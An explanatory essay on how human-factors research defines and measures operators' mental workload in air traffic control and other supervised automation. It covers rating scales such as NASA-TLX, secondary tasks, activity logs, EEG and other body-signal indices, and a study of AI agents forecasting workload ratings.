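# Measuring operators' mental workload in safety-critical automation, and the limit it sets on throughput

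## What the operator does, and what workload means

An air traffic controller keeps aircraft safely apart. For flights en route between airports, the controller works a sector, a block of airspace with fixed boundaries, and is responsible for every aircraft inside it. Pilots call by radio as they enter. The controller replies, tells them to climb, descend or turn, looks ahead for pairs of aircraft whose paths will bring them too close together, and hands each aircraft to the next sector's controller as it leaves. Radar and software show the controller the traffic, and the controller decides what instructions to give and gives them.

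Each extra aircraft adds work in two ways. It needs its own calls and instructions, and this work grows in proportion to the traffic. It could also conflict with any aircraft already in the sector, so the work of checking for conflicts grows faster than the traffic. Suppose, for illustration, that an aircraft takes 15 minutes to cross the sector and needs one minute of the controller's time for radio calls and handover. With six aircraft present at any moment, the controller spends 6 minutes out of every 15 on these routines, or 40% of the time. With twelve aircraft the share is 80%, and with fifteen it would be 100%. Going from six aircraft to twelve also raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 15 to 66. The controller can dismiss most pairs at a glance, because the aircraft are at different heights or flying apart, but still has to check them.

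Long before that, a supervisor has to add a second controller, split the sector in two, or make aircraft wait on the ground or in a holding pattern. In busy American sectors, a second controller assists the one on the radio. Splitting a sector also takes a second person. A faster computer doesn't raise the limit on what one controller can handle as long as a person has to understand and settle each case. The same limit applies to people who supervise driverless vehicles remotely or approve the actions of software. Researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have spent decades trying to measure how close an operator is to that limit. They usually call what they measure mental workload.

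### Doing, approving, stepping in

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, monitors it and steps in when needed. How much of the work still requires the person depends on the arrangement. A controller without such a system spots the conflict, works out a turn and radios it to the pilot herself. With an approval system, software finds the conflict and proposes the turn, but nothing happens until she accepts it. If she works by exception, the software sends the turn itself, and she acts only when it signals that it needs help or when she sees something wrong.

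A controller who approves a proposed turn doesn't have to devise it, but she still has to judge it. If she takes that seriously, she has to look at much the same traffic she would have studied to devise the turn herself. She also has to review every case, which makes her a bottleneck. Working by exception removes that bottleneck because only a fraction of cases, the escalation rate, reaches her. But those are likely to be the awkward ones, and she may not know what led up to them.

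She also has to keep watching in between. In *Human Mental Workload* (2022), a survey of the field, Longo, Wickens and colleagues noted that automation can reduce a person's part in the work without reducing the workload, because even boring work can be taxing when an automated system requires continued attention. They also mention the airbag as a case where supervision makes no sense. It has to fire far faster than any driver could approve it, so its designers leave the driver out.

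### Counting the work and weighing it

*Taskload* is the external demand on the operator, measured in aircraft, calls or alarms per hour. *Mental workload* is the share of a person's limited mental capacity that a task takes up, which many authors call "cognitive load". *Utilisation* is the fraction of the operator's time that identifiable tasks occupy, such as the 40% and 80% in the invented sector. *Throughput* is what the whole system completes per unit of time. A sector that handles twelve aircraft at a time, each taking 15 minutes to cross, has a throughput of 48 aircraft an hour.

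*Capacity*, used alone, means the highest demand that the operator is judged able to handle safely, by a stated criterion. Someone has to choose that criterion. The invented figures don't show whether 80% utilisation is safe, and air traffic services have had to set their own numerical workload thresholds.

Utilisation can be a poor measure of workload, even though it can be measured with a stopwatch. A controller who stares in silence at two converging aircraft, trying to decide which to turn, is doing nothing that an observer could tick off on a list, but she may have no attention left for anything else.

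Taskload and workload also differ, as when a trainee and a controller with fifteen years on the sector handle the same twelve aircraft. The veteran knows where the afternoon arrivals start their descent, sees that only two of the twelve could conflict, and separates them with one early turn. The trainee checks the aircraft pair by pair, tries to remember which pairs are already safe, and rehearses the next call while a pilot is still talking. An observer would count the same number of aircraft, and perhaps of radio calls, for both controllers, even though only the trainee is close to the limit.

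The international standard ISO 10075-1 distinguishes mental stress from mental strain. Mental stress is the total of outside influences that affect a person mentally, and the term is neutral and doesn't imply distress. Mental strain is the immediate effect of those influences on the person. *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, a paper about control rooms, describes taskload as a key part of stress, and strain as also depending on the person's abilities, experience, personality and ways of coping. A limit on the number of aircraft per hour therefore limits taskload, and it protects only those operators who can handle the workload that this much traffic gives them.

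### One pool or several

Theories of limited capacity agree that a person can do only so much thinking at once, but they disagree about what runs out. The simpler view is that people have a single pool of attention. *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, a paper on measuring workload from brain signals, credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman with the idea that people have limited resources for processing information, and that workload is the demand tasks make on those resources. If there is one pool, only the total demand matters when someone does two tasks at once. If, for example, a controller is using 60% of her attention on the radar display and gets a second job that needs 50%, one or both jobs will suffer, whatever the second job is.

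Christopher Wickens, one of the authors of the 2022 survey, divided the pool. His multiple resource theory, as Longo and colleagues describe it, separates resources in four ways:

- perceiving and thinking, as against responding
- seeing, as against hearing
- spatial material, as against words and symbols
- within vision, focal sight for detail, as against ambient sight for the surroundings

Two tasks get in each other's way when they need the same resource, and do so less when they need different ones.

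The theories make different predictions about a controller who is watching two converging aircraft and must also take in a change to a third aircraft's route. She could read the change in a text window or hear it from a colleague. If reading and hearing are equally demanding in themselves, the single-pool view predicts that both will interfere equally with her watching. Wickens's theory predicts that the text will interfere more, because she needs her eyes for both tasks. If she were on the telephone instead of watching aircraft, Wickens's theory would predict that the spoken message interferes more, because she would have to listen to it and the call at once.

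Wickens's view seems closer to ordinary experience, but it makes workload harder to express. If there are several pools, a task takes up a different share of each. A controller listening to two pilots at once may have no auditory capacity left but plenty of visual capacity. Anyone who reports a single workload figure has either assumed one pool or chosen a rule for combining several, and the choice of rule can change which operators appear overloaded.

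### Sixty-eight definitions

The concept of mental workload goes back to the 1940s, according to *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, and the field still has no agreed definition. Longo and colleagues found 68 definitions by screening the first thousand Google Scholar results for "mental workload" and the first thousand for "cognitive workload", then following up the references.

Many of these definitions are similar, but others would lead to opposite rankings of the same two people. In five of them, workload is the difference between the resources a person has and the resources the task demands. In three, it is the proportion of total capacity in use. Suppose, in made-up units that nobody can measure, that one operator has 10 units of capacity and her task needs 8, while a colleague has 5 and his task needs 3.5. She is using 80% of her capacity and he is using 70% of his, so her workload is higher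 by proportion. But she has 2 units to spare and he has 1.5, so his workload is higher by difference. Three further definitions use the ratio of what the person has to what the task requires, which, read literally, goes down as the work gets harder.

Longo and colleagues give several reasons for the disorder in definitions. The definitions come from different disciplines and rest on different theories, which researchers rarely compare. Workload depends on the person as well as the task. And many researchers outside the specialism use "mental workload" to mean the difficulty they built into an experiment. This last habit probably does the most harm, because it confuses workload with taskload. A brain signal that distinguishes the easy condition of an experiment from the hard one tracks taskload, but it may not track the participants' workload, and researchers who use one term for both can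 overlook this.

Longo and colleagues propose a broad definition of mental workload as the degree to which a task activates a finite pool of limited resources over time, allowing for the surroundings, the situation, and the operator's characteristics, effort and attention. The definition has no unit and no threshold for excessive activation. They offer it as a foundation and ask researchers to establish upper and lower bounds for each resource in each person, which is a very large programme of work.

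The share-of-capacity definition expresses workload as a proportion. It is close to a definition by Eggemeier and colleagues, quoted in *Dual Frequency Head Maps*, in which workload is the portion of the operator's capacity that the system's demands require. It suits questions about throughput because it indicates how much more work a person could take on. However, it cannot show how far demands exceed a controller's capacity, because a share of capacity cannot go above 100%.

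### Too much and too little

Overload begins when the work demands more than the operator can do in the time available. Results can look normal for a while, because operators work harder, shorten their calls and postpone whatever can wait. The postponed tasks then add to the next few minutes' traffic, and a controller who was barely coping can quickly fall behind.

Underload is a different failure, in which the operator has too little to do, attention drifts, and the response to an event comes late or not at all. One explanation in the survey by Longo and colleagues is malleable attentional resources theory, which holds that attentional capacity itself varies with demand. On that theory, a person has less attention to bring to a sudden emergency after a quiet hour than after a moderately busy one. The stronger evidence on underload concerns long watches for rare signals. Overload and underload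 call for opposite remedies, because taking tasks away helps an overloaded operator but may worsen underload.

Textbooks often combine both failures in one curve, the inverted U, which plots performance against arousal, meaning how alert or worked up a person is. Performance peaks at a moderate level of arousal and falls on either side. Some writers relabel the arousal axis "workload". The source usually cited for the curve is *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, by Yerkes and Dodson (1908), but that experiment studied how the strength of a stimulus affects the speed of habit formation, not arousal or workload.

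Yerkes and Dodson trained forty mice to enter a white box and avoid a black one, giving a mouse an electric shock whenever it started into the black one. Each mouse had ten trials a morning until it went three days in a row without a mistake. Its score was the number of trials it needed before the mistakes stopped. Yerkes and Dodson varied the strength of the shock and how easily a mouse could tell the boxes apart by brightness. They expected stronger shocks to teach faster, up to the point of injury.

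| Telling the boxes apart | Mice at each shock strength | Shock that taught fastest (experimenters' units) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 420, the strongest they would risk |
| Medium | 4 | about 300, of three strengths tried |
| Hard | 2 | 195, of four strengths tried |

The hump appeared in two of the three conditions. On the easy task, the mice learned faster as the shocks grew stronger, apart from a small irregularity that Yerkes and Dodson attributed to the small number of animals. They also admitted that they might have missed the best shock strength for the medium task, because they tried only three. They plotted the speed of learning under punishment. They did not measure arousal, and no mouse was doing a skilled job it already knew.

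Teigen (1994), in *Yerkes-Dodson*, traced the law's history from that starting point, and Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, argued for abandoning it. They described the 1908 report as "more cited than read" and only tangentially related to human performance under stress, and they argued that the idea of a single quantity called arousal had also failed. Yet the 2022 survey, which Hancock co-wrote, still lists an arousal theory, in which performance is best at moderate arousal, among the theories that workload researchers use.

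Some evidence supports an inverted U between arousal and performance. *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships* lists later replications in cats, rats and people, though the same passage describes the mouse experiment as if the experimenters had varied arousal, when they had varied a shock. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports an inverted U in mice between pupil size, a common stand-in for arousal, and the probability that the animal was in its best state of performance. *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* describes broad agreement that a middle range of arousal is best, though the exact shape of the relationship is still disputed.

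The curve is harder to find in people. In *Daily arousal variation has little effect on sustained attention performance* (Bond, Machida and Johnson, 2023), five volunteers took a five-minute attention test and rated their own sleepiness every hour from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., on two days a fortnight apart. Another 161 people took the test once. Neither group showed the predicted inverted U. This is weak evidence against the curve as a whole, because ordinary daytime sleepiness covers only the middle of the range, and the five volunteers were the three experimenters and two relatives. But it does suggest that any peak is fairly flat within a normal working day.

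A supervisor can't use any of this to decide how much traffic to give a controller. Arousal doesn't always rise with workload, and a controller may be frightened with two aircraft on the display and calm with twelve. Even if moderate arousal is best, the curve doesn't show how many aircraft produce it.

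## Measuring workload from ratings, second tasks and activity records

The simplest way to measure a controller's workload is to ask her to rate how hard the last half-hour was. Researchers rely on such ratings more than on any other measure, and often judge other measures by whether they agree with the ratings. Without putting sensors on her body, they can also give her a small extra task and see how well she does it, or go through the logs and video from her workplace.

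### The NASA Task Load Index

The best-known questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, or TLX, which researchers at the American space agency's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. NASA lets anyone use, translate or alter it without permission. As NASA's manual explains, the person first rates six aspects of the task she has just done, marking each on a line of 20 equal intervals that converts to a score from 0 to 100:

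- mental demand: how much thinking, deciding, remembering and searching the task took
- physical demand: how much pushing, pulling, turning and so on
- temporal demand: how much time pressure she felt
- performance: how successful she thinks she was
- effort: how hard she had to work to do that well
- frustration: how insecure, discouraged, irritated or stressed she felt

Five of the lines run from low to high, but Performance runs from good to poor, so a high mark there means she thinks she did badly. According to the manual, this has confused people.

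In the second part, she compares the six scales in all 15 possible pairs. For each pair, such as effort and mental demand, she picks the scale that contributed more to the workload of this task. The number of times she picks a scale is its weight, from 0 to 5, and the weights always add up to 15. To get the overall score, the researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the six products and divides by 15.

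Here is an example, with invented figures, for a controller after a busy half-hour:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Performance | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Frustration | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 975 |

Her score is 975 / 15 = 65. The plain average of the six ratings is 49, because it gives physical demand, which she never picked, the same weight as mental demand.

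The case for weights is that people mean different things by "workload". Hart and Staveland pointed out in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* that one person's rating may reflect time pressure and another's the effort she put in. Weights also help to identify the source of the workload. Six men who tried thirteen laboratory tasks for Hart and Staveland picked mental demand as the main source in logical reasoning, and physical demand in keeping an unstable display under control. A supervisor would try a different remedy for time pressure than for hard decisions.

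The paired comparisons are a crude way to get weights, though. *Weight watchers*, a critique of the method, shows that anyone who answers consistently must end up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, as the invented controller did. The top scale then counts for exactly a third of the score, even if she thinks it accounted for nearly all her workload, and she can't directly say that two scales mattered equally. Many researchers now skip the pairs and average or add up the six ratings, which is called Raw TLX. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic TLX*, give the usual reason, that the weighting takes time and its benefit is unclear.

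With or without weights, the score has no physical unit. Hart and Staveland acknowledged that there is no actual workload to check a rating against and no clear zero, and that the step from 20 to 30 may not equal the step from 70 to 80. A controller who scores 60 isn't necessarily working twice as hard as one who scores 30. They also thought comparisons between different types of task were not generally meaningful. However, people tend to rank the same tasks in the same order, even when their scores are far apart.

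The ratings are also fairly stable. When people rated the same tasks again four weeks later, Hart and Staveland found a correlation of 0.83 between the two sets, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But ratings on a computer were 7 points higher on average than ratings on paper. This difference matters a good deal when setting a workload limit, because a controller who scores 57 on paper could exceed a limit of 60 just by switching to a screen. It hardly affects an experiment that uses one format throughout.

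### Ratings during the work

The six ratings take less than a minute, still too long for a controller with pilots calling. If she fills in the form afterwards, she has to give one set of ratings, from memory, for an hour in which her workload varied. To get around this, NASA's manual suggests replaying a video of the session and stopping it after each segment for a rating. In a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation, the ratings people gave during a replay correlated highly with those they had given at the time.

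The other way is to ask a much shorter question during the work. In *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, a light flashes in the controller's line of sight, usually every two minutes, and she presses one of five buttons to show how busy she is at that moment. The highest level means that she has no spare capacity and is losing track of the full picture. Researchers can plot the ratings across the session and see a ten-minute peak that a single score at the end would hide, but a single rating doesn't show whether the cause was time pressure or difficulty.

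In an older technique, the *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)*, the controller rates time load, mental effort and emotional stress at each prompt, each on three levels. In a 1995 comparison, SWAT seemed to disrupt controllers more than ISA did, judging by their scores on the simulated control task.

*An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996) reports a test of ISA, a one-number scale, on people tracking a moving target. Their ratings during the task agreed with their ratings at the end, with heart rate variability and with tracking error. But they tracked worse during the periods when they had to give ratings, whether they spoke the answer or pressed a button. Since tracking suffered with both ways of answering, part of the interference may come from deciding what rating to give.

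### The second task

A controller who answers the flashing light is in effect doing a small second task, and her response time is informative whichever button she presses. The second-task method measures such delays deliberately. Researchers first time a person on something simple, such as pressing a key when she hears a tone, with nothing else to do. Then they give her the main task, tell her to put it first, and ask her to answer the tones as well as she can. She has only the capacity left over from the main task for the tones, so if she answers more slowly or misses more of them, researchers infer that the main task is taking up more of her capacity.

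Suppose a controller answers a tone in 0.4 seconds when she is idle, 0.6 seconds with six aircraft and 1.1 seconds with twelve. She keeps the aircraft safely apart throughout, so her control of the traffic looks equally good at both levels. But the delay added by the traffic grows from 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, which is evidence that she has less spare capacity with twelve aircraft. It doesn't show that twelve aircraft take three and a half times as much capacity as six, because nobody knows how to convert the delay into capacity used.

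The inference also depends on her following the instructions. If she starts giving the tones more attention, she will answer them faster but may handle the traffic less well, so researchers have to score both tasks. If Wickens is right that people have several pools of attention, the choice of second task also matters, because tones mainly test how much attention she has left for listening.

Kuo and colleagues object that the extra task can inflate the workload it is meant to measure. The ISA experiment shows that this is a real problem, and it would be dangerous with live traffic. A controller might also change how she works to leave time for the tones, for instance by turning aircraft earlier and more widely. One compromise is to time a minor task that is already part of the job, such as acknowledging a routine message. But a sensible controller leaves routine messages until later, so a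 long delay may reflect her priorities more than her capacity.

### Logs and what they leave out

Digital records avoid this problem because the operator does nothing extra. Control rooms and remote supervision centres can log radio use, mouse clicks and alarms all day at little cost.

| Record | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Radio time | How much of each minute goes on calls | Planning between calls; calls get shorter under pressure |
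| Clicks and keystrokes | How often the operator acts through the software | Reading, comparing, and deciding to do nothing; clumsy software adds clicks |
| Response delay | The time from an alert to the first action | Whether she was thinking, busy elsewhere or looking away |
| Open cases | The size of the backlog | How hard each case is; whether she is holding one back on purpose |
| Video | Where she faces and what her hands do | What she is thinking about |

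Most of these records measure taskload or utilisation, and researchers have to infer workload from them. This inference is weakest when operators are thinking silently, because the log doesn't record it. For example, if two people supervising driverless vehicles each approve a proposed detour after 20 seconds, one may have checked it against the roadworks and considered and rejected a second route, while the other spent 18 of those seconds eating. Their logs would be identical. A dispatch system that treats a gap in the log as spare capacity could therefore send the next case to the person who is thinking hardest.

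Video should help, because it shows what people do between clicks. In *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues for Interpretable Cognitive Workload*, Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied ten people assembling a gearbox while a robot arm handed them parts. A depth camera tracked each person's head, upper body and hands, and software assigned their attention to one of four areas: the assembly space, the parts store, the instructions or the robot. The software then computed five indicators. Three are the shares of time spent on assembly, the store and the instructions. The fourth counts switches of attention between areas, weighting some kinds of switch more than others. The fifth, hesitation, is the share of time working with the robot in which the person's hands were almost still. The framework combines the five into one workload index, using fixed weights based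 on a questionnaire and expert judgement.

The experiment had three levels of difficulty, which differed in how much the robot delivered. Average Raw TLX ratings, presumably out of 20, rose with difficulty from 6.75 to 7.26 to 8.45, and the rise was just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The evidence for the video index is weaker. Xiong and colleagues report no test of whether it rose with difficulty or agreed with the ratings. They found a significant association between the index and features of the person's heartbeat in seven of the nine people with complete data, but they give only p values, not its direction or strength. One of the nine p values is negative, which is impossible, so the table contains at least one error.

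Silent thinking is a problem for this index too. Someone who stops to puzzle over a gear while the robot is idle isn't counted as hesitating, but someone who stands waiting for a slow robot is. Three of the indicators are shares of the same time, so a task could also become much harder without changing them, as long as people kept facing the same places. Xiong and colleagues call their index a behavioural proxy rather than a direct measure of workload, which seems right.

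### Forecasting ratings with simulated users

All of these methods need a person to do the work first. Kuo and colleagues asked whether AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out tasks, could forecast the TLX ratings. They recruited 162 people online, 54 for each of three computer tasks: drafting an email, buying items on a mock shopping site, and solving a mystery by questioning a chatbot. Everyone did three versions of their task: a baseline, one in which the task itself was more complex, and one with an added nuisance, such as a shopping site that showed item names only when the pointer was over them.

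The agents, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the same tasks under four sets of instructions. They either only read the materials or did the task by writing the email, clicking through the site or questioning the chatbot. They also answered either as an AI estimating a person's workload or as if they were the person. Doing the task and answering as the person worked best in all three tasks, and those ratings correlated with human ratings at up to 0.834.

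That figure flatters the agents a little. Each correlation runs over 54 pairs of averages, one for every combination of three participant groups, three versions and six TLX scales. An agent that knew only that emails take thought and hardly any muscle would get some of the way there without telling an easy email from a hard one. The totals, out of 600, are a tougher test:

| Task | Who rated it | Baseline | More complex | Added nuisance |
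|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | People | 287.9 | 317.6 | 308.4 |
| Email | Best agents | 57.2 | 92.2 | 111.5 |
| Shopping | People | 121.7 | 158.4 | 200.7 |
| Shopping | Best agents | 118.8 | 184.7 | 150.3 |
| Chatbot | People | 276.5 | 344.9 | 314.4 |
| Chatbot | Best agents | 102.2 | 137.9 | 133.2 |

The agents always correctly rated both altered versions as harder than the baseline, but on the shopping site they got the order of the two wrong by a wide margin. They also reversed the order for the email task, where the difference between the human ratings was small and not statistically significant. Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.5 both made the same reversal when the email task was repeated, so it isn't specific to one model. Rescaling the agents' scores brought them much closer to the human ones, but Kuo and colleagues derived the rescaling from the same human ratings they used to test it.

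A designer could reasonably use such forecasts to catch a change that makes a screen worse. Using them to choose between two new designs is riskier, because the agents failed at that comparison. Nobody in the study was operating a safety-critical system, and even a perfect forecast would predict only how people rate their workload.

### When the measures disagree

Ratings, performance and body signals such as heart rate can indicate different levels of workload for the same task. Researchers call this dissociation.

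Hart and Staveland describe a tracking experiment that varied how rapidly the movement to be followed changed. Performance differed sharply between the versions, but workload ratings differed little. The change in difficulty explained only 8.96% of the variance in scores on a forerunner of the TLX and 6.16% on SWAT, where the effect wasn't statistically significant.

Hart and Staveland wrote that neither questionnaire was sensitive enough to measure workload validly. This was one of their reasons for replacing the forerunner's weights with the task-specific ones in the TLX. On this reading, there is one true workload, and the faster task raised it, but the ratings did not show the increase.

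The percentages may exaggerate the failure, however. People use rating scales very differently, and Hart and Staveland cite experiments in which the standard deviation of the ratings was more than half the mean. In an invented example, everyone rates the fast version 12 points above the slow one, but people's average ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. Difficulty then explains only about 8% of the total variance, even though everyone noticed it. If the published percentages also include differences between people, they are compatible with a clear effect on everyone's ratings.

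Alternatively, workload may not be one quantity, in which case the measures need not agree. In the tracking task, the target may have moved too fast for people to follow, so they made more errors while trying about as hard as before, and rated their effort accurately. The opposite happens when a controller takes on four more aircraft and makes no mistakes but is exhausted afterwards. Her workload rating reflects effort that her performance doesn't show. People do seem to distinguish effort from performance. In Hart and Staveland's validation study, ratings of overall workload correlated at 0.84 with ratings of effort, but at only 0.46 with people's ratings of their own performance.

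A second task could help decide between the interpretations. If people responded to tones more slowly while tracking the faster target, the tracking was using more capacity and the ratings did not reflect it. If they responded just as quickly, the extra errors probably had some other cause. This test isn't conclusive, because on Wickens's theory responding to tones might draw on a pool of capacity that tracking hardly uses.

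Anyone who sets a limit has to choose a measure before theorists settle this, and it makes sense to base the choice on the failure they want to prevent. Errors in the main task are the most direct warning of an accident, but they come late because a skilled operator can keep performance up by working harder. A second task can show earlier that the operator is running out of spare capacity, though it interferes somewhat with the main task. Ratings deserve attention even when they look wrong because, as Hart and Staveland note, operators who believe they are overloaded may start dropping tasks and lowering their standards, however light the traffic is.

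## Measuring workload from brain, eye and heart signals

Ratings and second tasks interrupt the work, and logs don't record silent thinking. Sensors on the body could avoid both problems. A controller can mostly ignore them once they are in place, and they keep recording while she silently decides what to do about two converging aircraft. Many research groups use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up small voltages from the brain. Others film the eyes, time the heartbeat or shine light through the forehead.

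These sensors record only voltage, light or time. Software converts these measurements into a workload index in several steps, each of which can go wrong.

### From electrodes to an index

The voltage at each electrode rises and falls in several rhythms at once. Two of them have a long history in workload research: theta, at 4 to 8 cycles a second, and alpha, at 8 to 12. When a task gets harder, theta usually gets stronger over the front of the head, and alpha gets weaker over the parietal area, towards the back. Radüntz, Fürstenau and colleagues (2020), in *Indexing Mental Workload During Simulated Air Traffic Control Tasks*, tested an index that relies on this pair of changes. They went from sensor to score as follows:

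1. **Recording.** A cap with 25 electrodes measured the voltage 500 times a second.
2. **Cleaning.** Blinks and muscle movements also produce voltages, often larger than the brain's. A filter removed everything slower than 0.5 or faster than 40 cycles a second. A technique called independent component analysis then separated the recording into 25 underlying signals, and the researchers threw out the ones that looked like interference, on average 16 of the 25.
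3. **Windows.** Software cut the recording into one-second windows, each starting half a second after the last.
4. **Features.** For each window, it computed the power (roughly, the strength) of theta at the frontal electrodes and of alpha at the parietal ones.
5. **Personal baseline.** It converted each power into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below that person's average. The averages came from the first minute of each scenario.
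6. **Classification.** A classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort things into categories, labelled each window 1 (low workload), 2 (moderate) or 3 (high). It had learned from 54 people doing standard mental tasks in a laboratory.
7. **Score.** The software averaged the labels over 30 seconds and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100.

The score is 0 if all 60 windows in the half-minute were low workload and 100 if all were high. Half a minute of only moderate windows scores 50, so Radüntz and colleagues' description of the score as the percentage of high-workload windows isn't quite right.

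This simpler example uses invented numbers and plain arithmetic instead of a trained classifier. A controller does an easy task and a hard task for calibration, then goes back to managing traffic. During the easy task, the standard deviation is 2 units for her theta power and 4 units for her alpha power.

| | Frontal theta | Theta z-score | Parietal alpha | Alpha z-score | Theta z minus alpha z |
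|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 10 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard task | 14 | +2 | 12 | −2 | 4 |
| Traffic | 13 | +1.5 | 14 | −1.5 | 3 |

The last column subtracts alpha because alpha falls as workload rises. If the easy task counts as 0 and the hard task as 100, her traffic scores 75, so her signals are three-quarters of the way from one calibration task to the other. This doesn't mean she is using 75% of her capacity, because nobody knows how much of it the hard task took. If she found the hard task fairly comfortable, 75 could be a light load.

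Real signals change much less than these. When Radüntz and colleagues raised the traffic from 25 to 55 aircraft an hour, average theta power at one frontal electrode rose from 16.5 to 18.2, and average alpha power at one parietal electrode fell from 26.1 to 25.1. The standard deviations, which seem to describe differences between people, were about 4 for theta and 6 for alpha. So more than doubling the traffic changed the signals less than two controllers ordinarily differ, which is why the procedure needs a personal baseline and a lot of averaging.

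### Pupils, gaze, heartbeat and blood flow

The pupil widens when a person concentrates. It starts to widen within about half a second and is widest a second or two after the demand, which is fast enough to follow a single decision. Light is the main confounder, because concentration usually widens the pupil by well under a millimetre, while a change in brightness can alter it by several. A tower controller's pupils will widen when she looks from a bright runway to a dim display, whether or not she is thinking hard. Researchers can keep the lighting constant in a laboratory, but they can hardly do so in a room with windows.

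The camera that measures the pupil can also track where the operator looks, how long each look lasts and how often she blinks. People tend to blink less when they have a lot to take in visually, and some scan a smaller part of the display when they are overloaded. A single look lasts a fraction of a second, but the software needs perhaps half a minute of looks to establish a pattern. The main confounder is the display. Twelve aircraft give her more places to look than six, so her gaze will change with the traffic even if she finds both levels easy. An index based on gaze can therefore end up measuring taskload rather than mental workload.

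Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between one heartbeat and the next, usually falls with mental effort. One common measure is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. In an invented example, a resting controller has intervals of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds. The differences are 50, −60 and 50, which give a value of 54 milliseconds. Under load, her intervals are 700, 710, 695 and 705 milliseconds, and the value falls to 12. Four intervals are far too few for a real measurement. Researchers commonly record for five minutes, by which time a short peak in traffic may be over.

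Breathing confounds heart-rate variability as a measure of workload, because the heart speeds up and slows down with each breath. Talking changes breathing, and air traffic controllers talk more when handling more aircraft. A controller's heart-rate variability may therefore track her time on the radio, which researchers could get from a log without using a sensor.

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skin and skull from a source on the forehead, and a detector a few centimetres away measures how much comes back. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood, which absorbs the light differently than oxygen-poor blood does. This blood takes time to arrive, so the signal peaks about five or six seconds after the brain activity. The light also passes through the scalp, where blood flow changes with blood pressure and stress. To correct for this, researchers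 put extra detectors close to the source, where they pick up almost only the scalp signal, and subtract that signal from the main measurement.

Combining sensors helps when their confounders differ. For example, a brighter screen changes the pupil but not the heartbeat. Combining them helps less with emotion, which can affect both. A frightened controller handling only two aircraft may have wide pupils and a fast, regular heartbeat, and adding more sensors of this kind would only strengthen the false impression that she is busy.

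### An index in the simulator

Most earlier experiments with simulated air traffic compared only an easy condition with a hard one. Radüntz and colleagues used four levels of traffic and tested their classifier on new people and a new task without retraining it. The classifier is now old, but the experiment still shows what an EEG index can and can't detect.

The 21 participants were 13 approach controllers, three tower controllers and five employees of the German Aerospace Center, which ran the simulator. They guided arriving aircraft in to land while staff playing the pilots answered by radio. Each participant worked through eight scenarios of 20 to 25 minutes, in random order over two days. The traffic was 25, 35, 45 or 55 aircraft an hour, and each level came up twice. In one of the two scenarios at each level, a pilot asked for priority around the eleventh minute because of a sick passenger.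 Every five minutes the participants rated their workload on the five-level ISA scale.

The index rose with traffic, and the differences between levels were statistically significant except between 35 and 45 aircraft an hour. Across the whole group, the index showed no effect from the sick-passenger request, although the participants did respond to it. At 45 aircraft an hour, for example, the median route of the aircraft in question was 40 nautical miles with the request and 48 without it.

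Radüntz and colleagues also tested whether the index was stable. They compared the first five minutes of the two scenarios at each traffic level, before the scenarios diverged, and found correlations between 0.67 and 0.81. Some of this may come from lasting differences between people, because anyone whose brain signals always produce a high score will raise the correlation regardless of workload.

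Radüntz and colleagues then split the participants by how much their own ratings had varied with the traffic. The index rose with traffic and with the sick passenger for the 12 whose ratings varied more, but neither effect was significant for the other nine. Ratings and body signals often disagree, so the researchers took this match as a sign that the index follows workload as people experience it. The flight data fit that interpretation, since at 55 aircraft an hour the nine still gave the priority flight a significantly shorter route, while the 12 no longer did so reliably. But nine people are too few to show that their index didn't change, and the effect of traffic on it only just missed significance (p = 0.064).

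A manager who sets a traffic limit needs to tell a heavy load from an excessive one, but at the top of the range the index couldn't distinguish 45 aircraft an hour from 55 among the 12 controllers. A single runway would hardly ever get 55 in reality, and Radüntz and colleagues suggest that the controllers changed how they worked to cope. The index hadn't reached its maximum, because the sick passenger still raised it at that level.

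These are also averages over two and a half minutes and across a group of people. They don't show how often the index would be right about one controller at one moment, which a warning light on her desk would depend on.

### Why accuracy can look near-perfect

Researchers usually judge a classifier's performance on single moments by its accuracy, the share of windows it puts in the correct category. They train it on some of the windows and test it on the rest. Radüntz and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Wilson and Russell in which a classifier distinguished two conditions for seven controllers with 97.5% accuracy.

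In *Rapid Mental Workload Detection of Air Traffic Controllers with Three EEG Sensors*, Li, Zhu and Shao (2024) recorded EEG from 41 licensed controllers in a simulator, using a full cap, then looked for a few electrodes that could replace it. A full cap takes a specialist to fit, and cleaning half an hour of recording with independent component analysis took them about half an hour. They chose three electrodes near the parietal area, where the cleaning made little difference. With these, their classifier was 100% accurate for 34 of the controllers and at least 98.6% accurate for the other seven.

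Li and colleagues don't make clear how they split the data. They write that they divided it at random into training and validation sets, but also that they used leave-one-out validation, with "each subject's sample" serving in turn as the test. The test was demanding if each person tested was new to the classifier, but very easy if windows from one person could be in both the training and test sets. They acknowledge that they fitted the model's settings to these 41 people and still had to verify the model on others, which suggests the easy version. Shao, Li and Sun (2024), in *Air Traffic Controller Workload Detection Based on EEG Signals*, describe a random split in a similar experiment with 16 controllers, with 70% of the data for training and 15% each for testing and validation.

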